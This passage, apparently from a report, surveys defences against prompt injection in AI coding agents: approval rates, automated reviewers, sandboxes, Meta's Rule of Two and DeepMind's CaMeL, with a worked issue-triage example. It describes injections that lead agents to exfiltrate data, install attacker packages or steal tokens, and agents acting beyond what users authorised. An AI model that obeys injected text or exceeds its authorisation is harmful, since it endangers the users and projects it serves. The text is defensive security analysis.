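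The review's general warning about classifiers still holds, because experiments by Nasr and colleagues directly support it. The 50% figure is best read as the reviewers' impression of a mixed literature.

### Approval by people and by models

An approval gate stops an attack only if the approver recognises a bad request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people seem to pay more attention when one question covers a whole piece of work.

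Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn some of them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing every command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI.

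In Claude Code's auto mode, a model replaces the human approver. It receives the developer's messages and the requested tool calls but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injection in those can't reach it directly. Codex's Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

| Test of automated approval | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | Blocked 89%; the testers refused 13.6% |
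| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had authorised | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| OpenAI: synthetic injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | Denied 99.3% |
| OpenAI: the same, with deletion and tampering included | Denied 90.2% |

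The comparison with paid testers makes a good case for auto mode over tired people, although Anthropic ran it and the commands were plainly dangerous. The test on real actions is harder because the agent was trying to help and the action resembled what the user had asked for. That test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. An attacker benefits from the same error when a malicious request looks like part of the job.

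Automated approval saves a lot of time. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They also write that red-teaming sometimes misled the automated reviewer, and that they don't expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees".

Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Even after making it the default, Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) showed that automated approval can misjudge harmful actions.

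### Sandboxes and credentials

A sandbox blocks access to everything outside its limits, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. It can also reduce the number of approval prompts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review checked the other 720, denied seven, and left three for the user to decide. The sample doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox would have stopped.

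Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Programming often requires both, for example to install a package. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can then misuse whatever access the owner permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sends out sensitive data in a plausible message because its sandbox allows outgoing email. The paper therefore recommends checking individual tool calls as well.

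Narrow credentials reduce what an attacker gains if the sandbox leaves something within reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. With a token that can only label issues in one repository, much of that is decided in advance. The GitInject tests give some idea of the effect. Keeping the workflow's token off the disk stopped the attacks that stole it but not the ones that misled the reviewer.

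A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. Whoever published the unauthorised Cline release used a token that the company thought it had revoked eight days earlier. A token that expired with each nightly run would have been useless by then. A short lifetime doesn't stop an attacker who controls the agent while it is running, because they can use the credential immediately. Owners also have to issue more credentials and deal with jobs that fail when one expires.

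### The Rule of Two in practice

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent at most two of these three things in a session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, for example by having a person approve its actions.

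One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes production systems. Because it has sensitive access and can change state, it is not allowed to read untrustworthy text. Its owner filters everything that enters its context by author, and people review material the filter wrongly excluded. Such an agent could work on colleagues' code but could not read a public bug report.

An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might browse the web without access to internal systems, then give up external communication before gaining that access. The switch must be one-way because text from the web is still in the agent's context.

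The rule is illustrated with hypothetical examples and has no measured success rates. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning. Given the approval data, this is a serious weakness for any agent that has all three properties and relies on supervision to satisfy the rule. Meta also expects the rule to suit some useful jobs poorly, such as background processes where nobody is available to approve actions.

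### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025. According to a description quoted in Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), it treats language models as untrusted components inside a secure program. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document. Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes that an attacker may have altered.

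1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When a step requires reading the notes, the interpreter passes them to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the requested values.
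4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security policies. If the address came from the notes and isn't on a trusted list, it blocks the email or asks the user.

Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models in 2023. This stops the attacker's text from adding a step to the plan, but the quarantined model might still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL adds the records and policies to catch this. They apply Hardy's earlier remedy for the confused deputy by attaching the right to use a piece of data to the data itself.

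According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. This is the share of tasks the system can handle with its guarantees in place, so it isn't comparable with the share of attacks a filter blocks. AgentDojo also consists mostly of office tasks, which are easier to plan in advance than programming.

The guarantees depend on policies that someone must write and maintain. Overly strict policies bring back the stream of prompts that people stop reading. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both problems and write that prompt injection is not fully solved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans run in a restricted form of Python, whose inherited features make it difficult to prove that no information leaks.

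CaMeL also can't carry out a task whose steps are in the untrusted text. If a user asks it to do whatever an email requests, the planning model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* calls this the "data requires action" failure.

### One triage agent under both designs

Suppose an open-source project wants an agent to sort new public issues. For each issue, the agent should add a label, look for duplicates, answer the reporter and, if possible, reproduce the bug. The maintainers also want it to check whether the issue matches a private security report.

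The agent must read untrustworthy text, because anyone can open an issue. Under the Rule of Two, the maintainers can therefore give it private access or let it act unsupervised, but not both. Without private access, the agent gets a token that can label and comment on this repository's issues, and no other secrets. With private access, it can only prepare drafts, and a maintainer decides what to post.

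The maintainers' request is the same for every issue, so CaMeL's planning model can write the program before anyone opens an issue. The quarantined model reads the issue and returns a label from a fixed list, along with the issue numbers of possible duplicates. The interpreter then applies the label.

| Job | Rule of Two, no private access | Rule of Two, drafts only | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the issue | Yes | After a maintainer approves | Yes, from the fixed list |
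| Find public duplicates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare it with private security reports | No | Yes, for the maintainer to read | Yes, if the policies keep the result private |
| Answer the reporter in its own words | Yes | After a maintainer approves | Only if a policy allows text derived from the issue |
| Follow the reporter's steps to reproduce the fault | Only on a separate machine with nothing worth stealing | After a maintainer approves | No, because the steps come from the issue |

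An issue title like the one in the Cline attack would achieve little under any of these designs. An agent without private access might still install the package if it had a shell, but the attacker's code could not reach a publishing token or a shared cache, provided the maintainers had also isolated the machine. If the agent could only produce drafts, the package would not be installed until a maintainer approved it, which they might do. Under CaMeL, the program contains no installation step, and the model that reads the title has no tools.

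An attacker could still get a serious bug labelled as trivial or an honest report marked as a duplicate. The agent without private access could also post abuse in the project's name, which is the gap in the rule that Willison pointed out.

The tasks lost under CaMeL matter more as the agent's role grows. CaMeL suits issue sorting fairly well because the routine is fixed. Bug fixing is harder to plan in advance because each error message affects what the agent should try next. If the agent had to write its plan before seeing any code, it would have to anticipate every such message or keep asking the maintainer.

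### Better models or less access

People disagree about whether better models will eventually make these restrictions unnecessary. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, claims that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still say prompt injection can be fixed. The companies' own publications are more cautious. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees, but write that "we do not live in that future today".

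The best evidence that models will solve the problem comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. It ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no approval checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
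| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three Claude models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. The models themselves therefore stopped nearly every attack, leaving auto mode almost nothing to catch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the automated reviewer cut successful attacks by about two thirds.

Anthropic paid for this test, and the browser tools used in it lacked the protections that both vendors build into their own. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. More importantly, the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues suggest that the result could change a great deal if attackers optimised against the model being tested. But those experiments used older models, so they don't show that the same methods would work on Opus 5.

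People who favour limits on access base their case on how the system works as well as on test results. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI calls the problem "a property of how these systems handle language" that training can't remove. Willison distrusts any filter that misses even a few attacks. He endorses the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

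That principle comes from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations (discussed in Willison, 2025). The researchers deliberately restrict agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models (quoted in Conffab, 2025).

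Part of the disagreement is about what counts as solving the problem. An attack success rate of 0.09% may be good enough for a developer whose agent reads a few strange web pages a week, especially if her laptop holds little of value, but it is much less reassuring for a project that lets anyone start its agent and gives that agent access to publishing credentials. Meta's position allows for both views, because it offers the Rule of Two only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

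For now, the evidence favours limiting an agent's access wherever a single successful attack would do great harm, because the protection doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried. But these limits do little against an attacker who only wants a reviewing agent to overlook a flaw. In that case, the owner depends on the model's judgement or on a person who reads the code.
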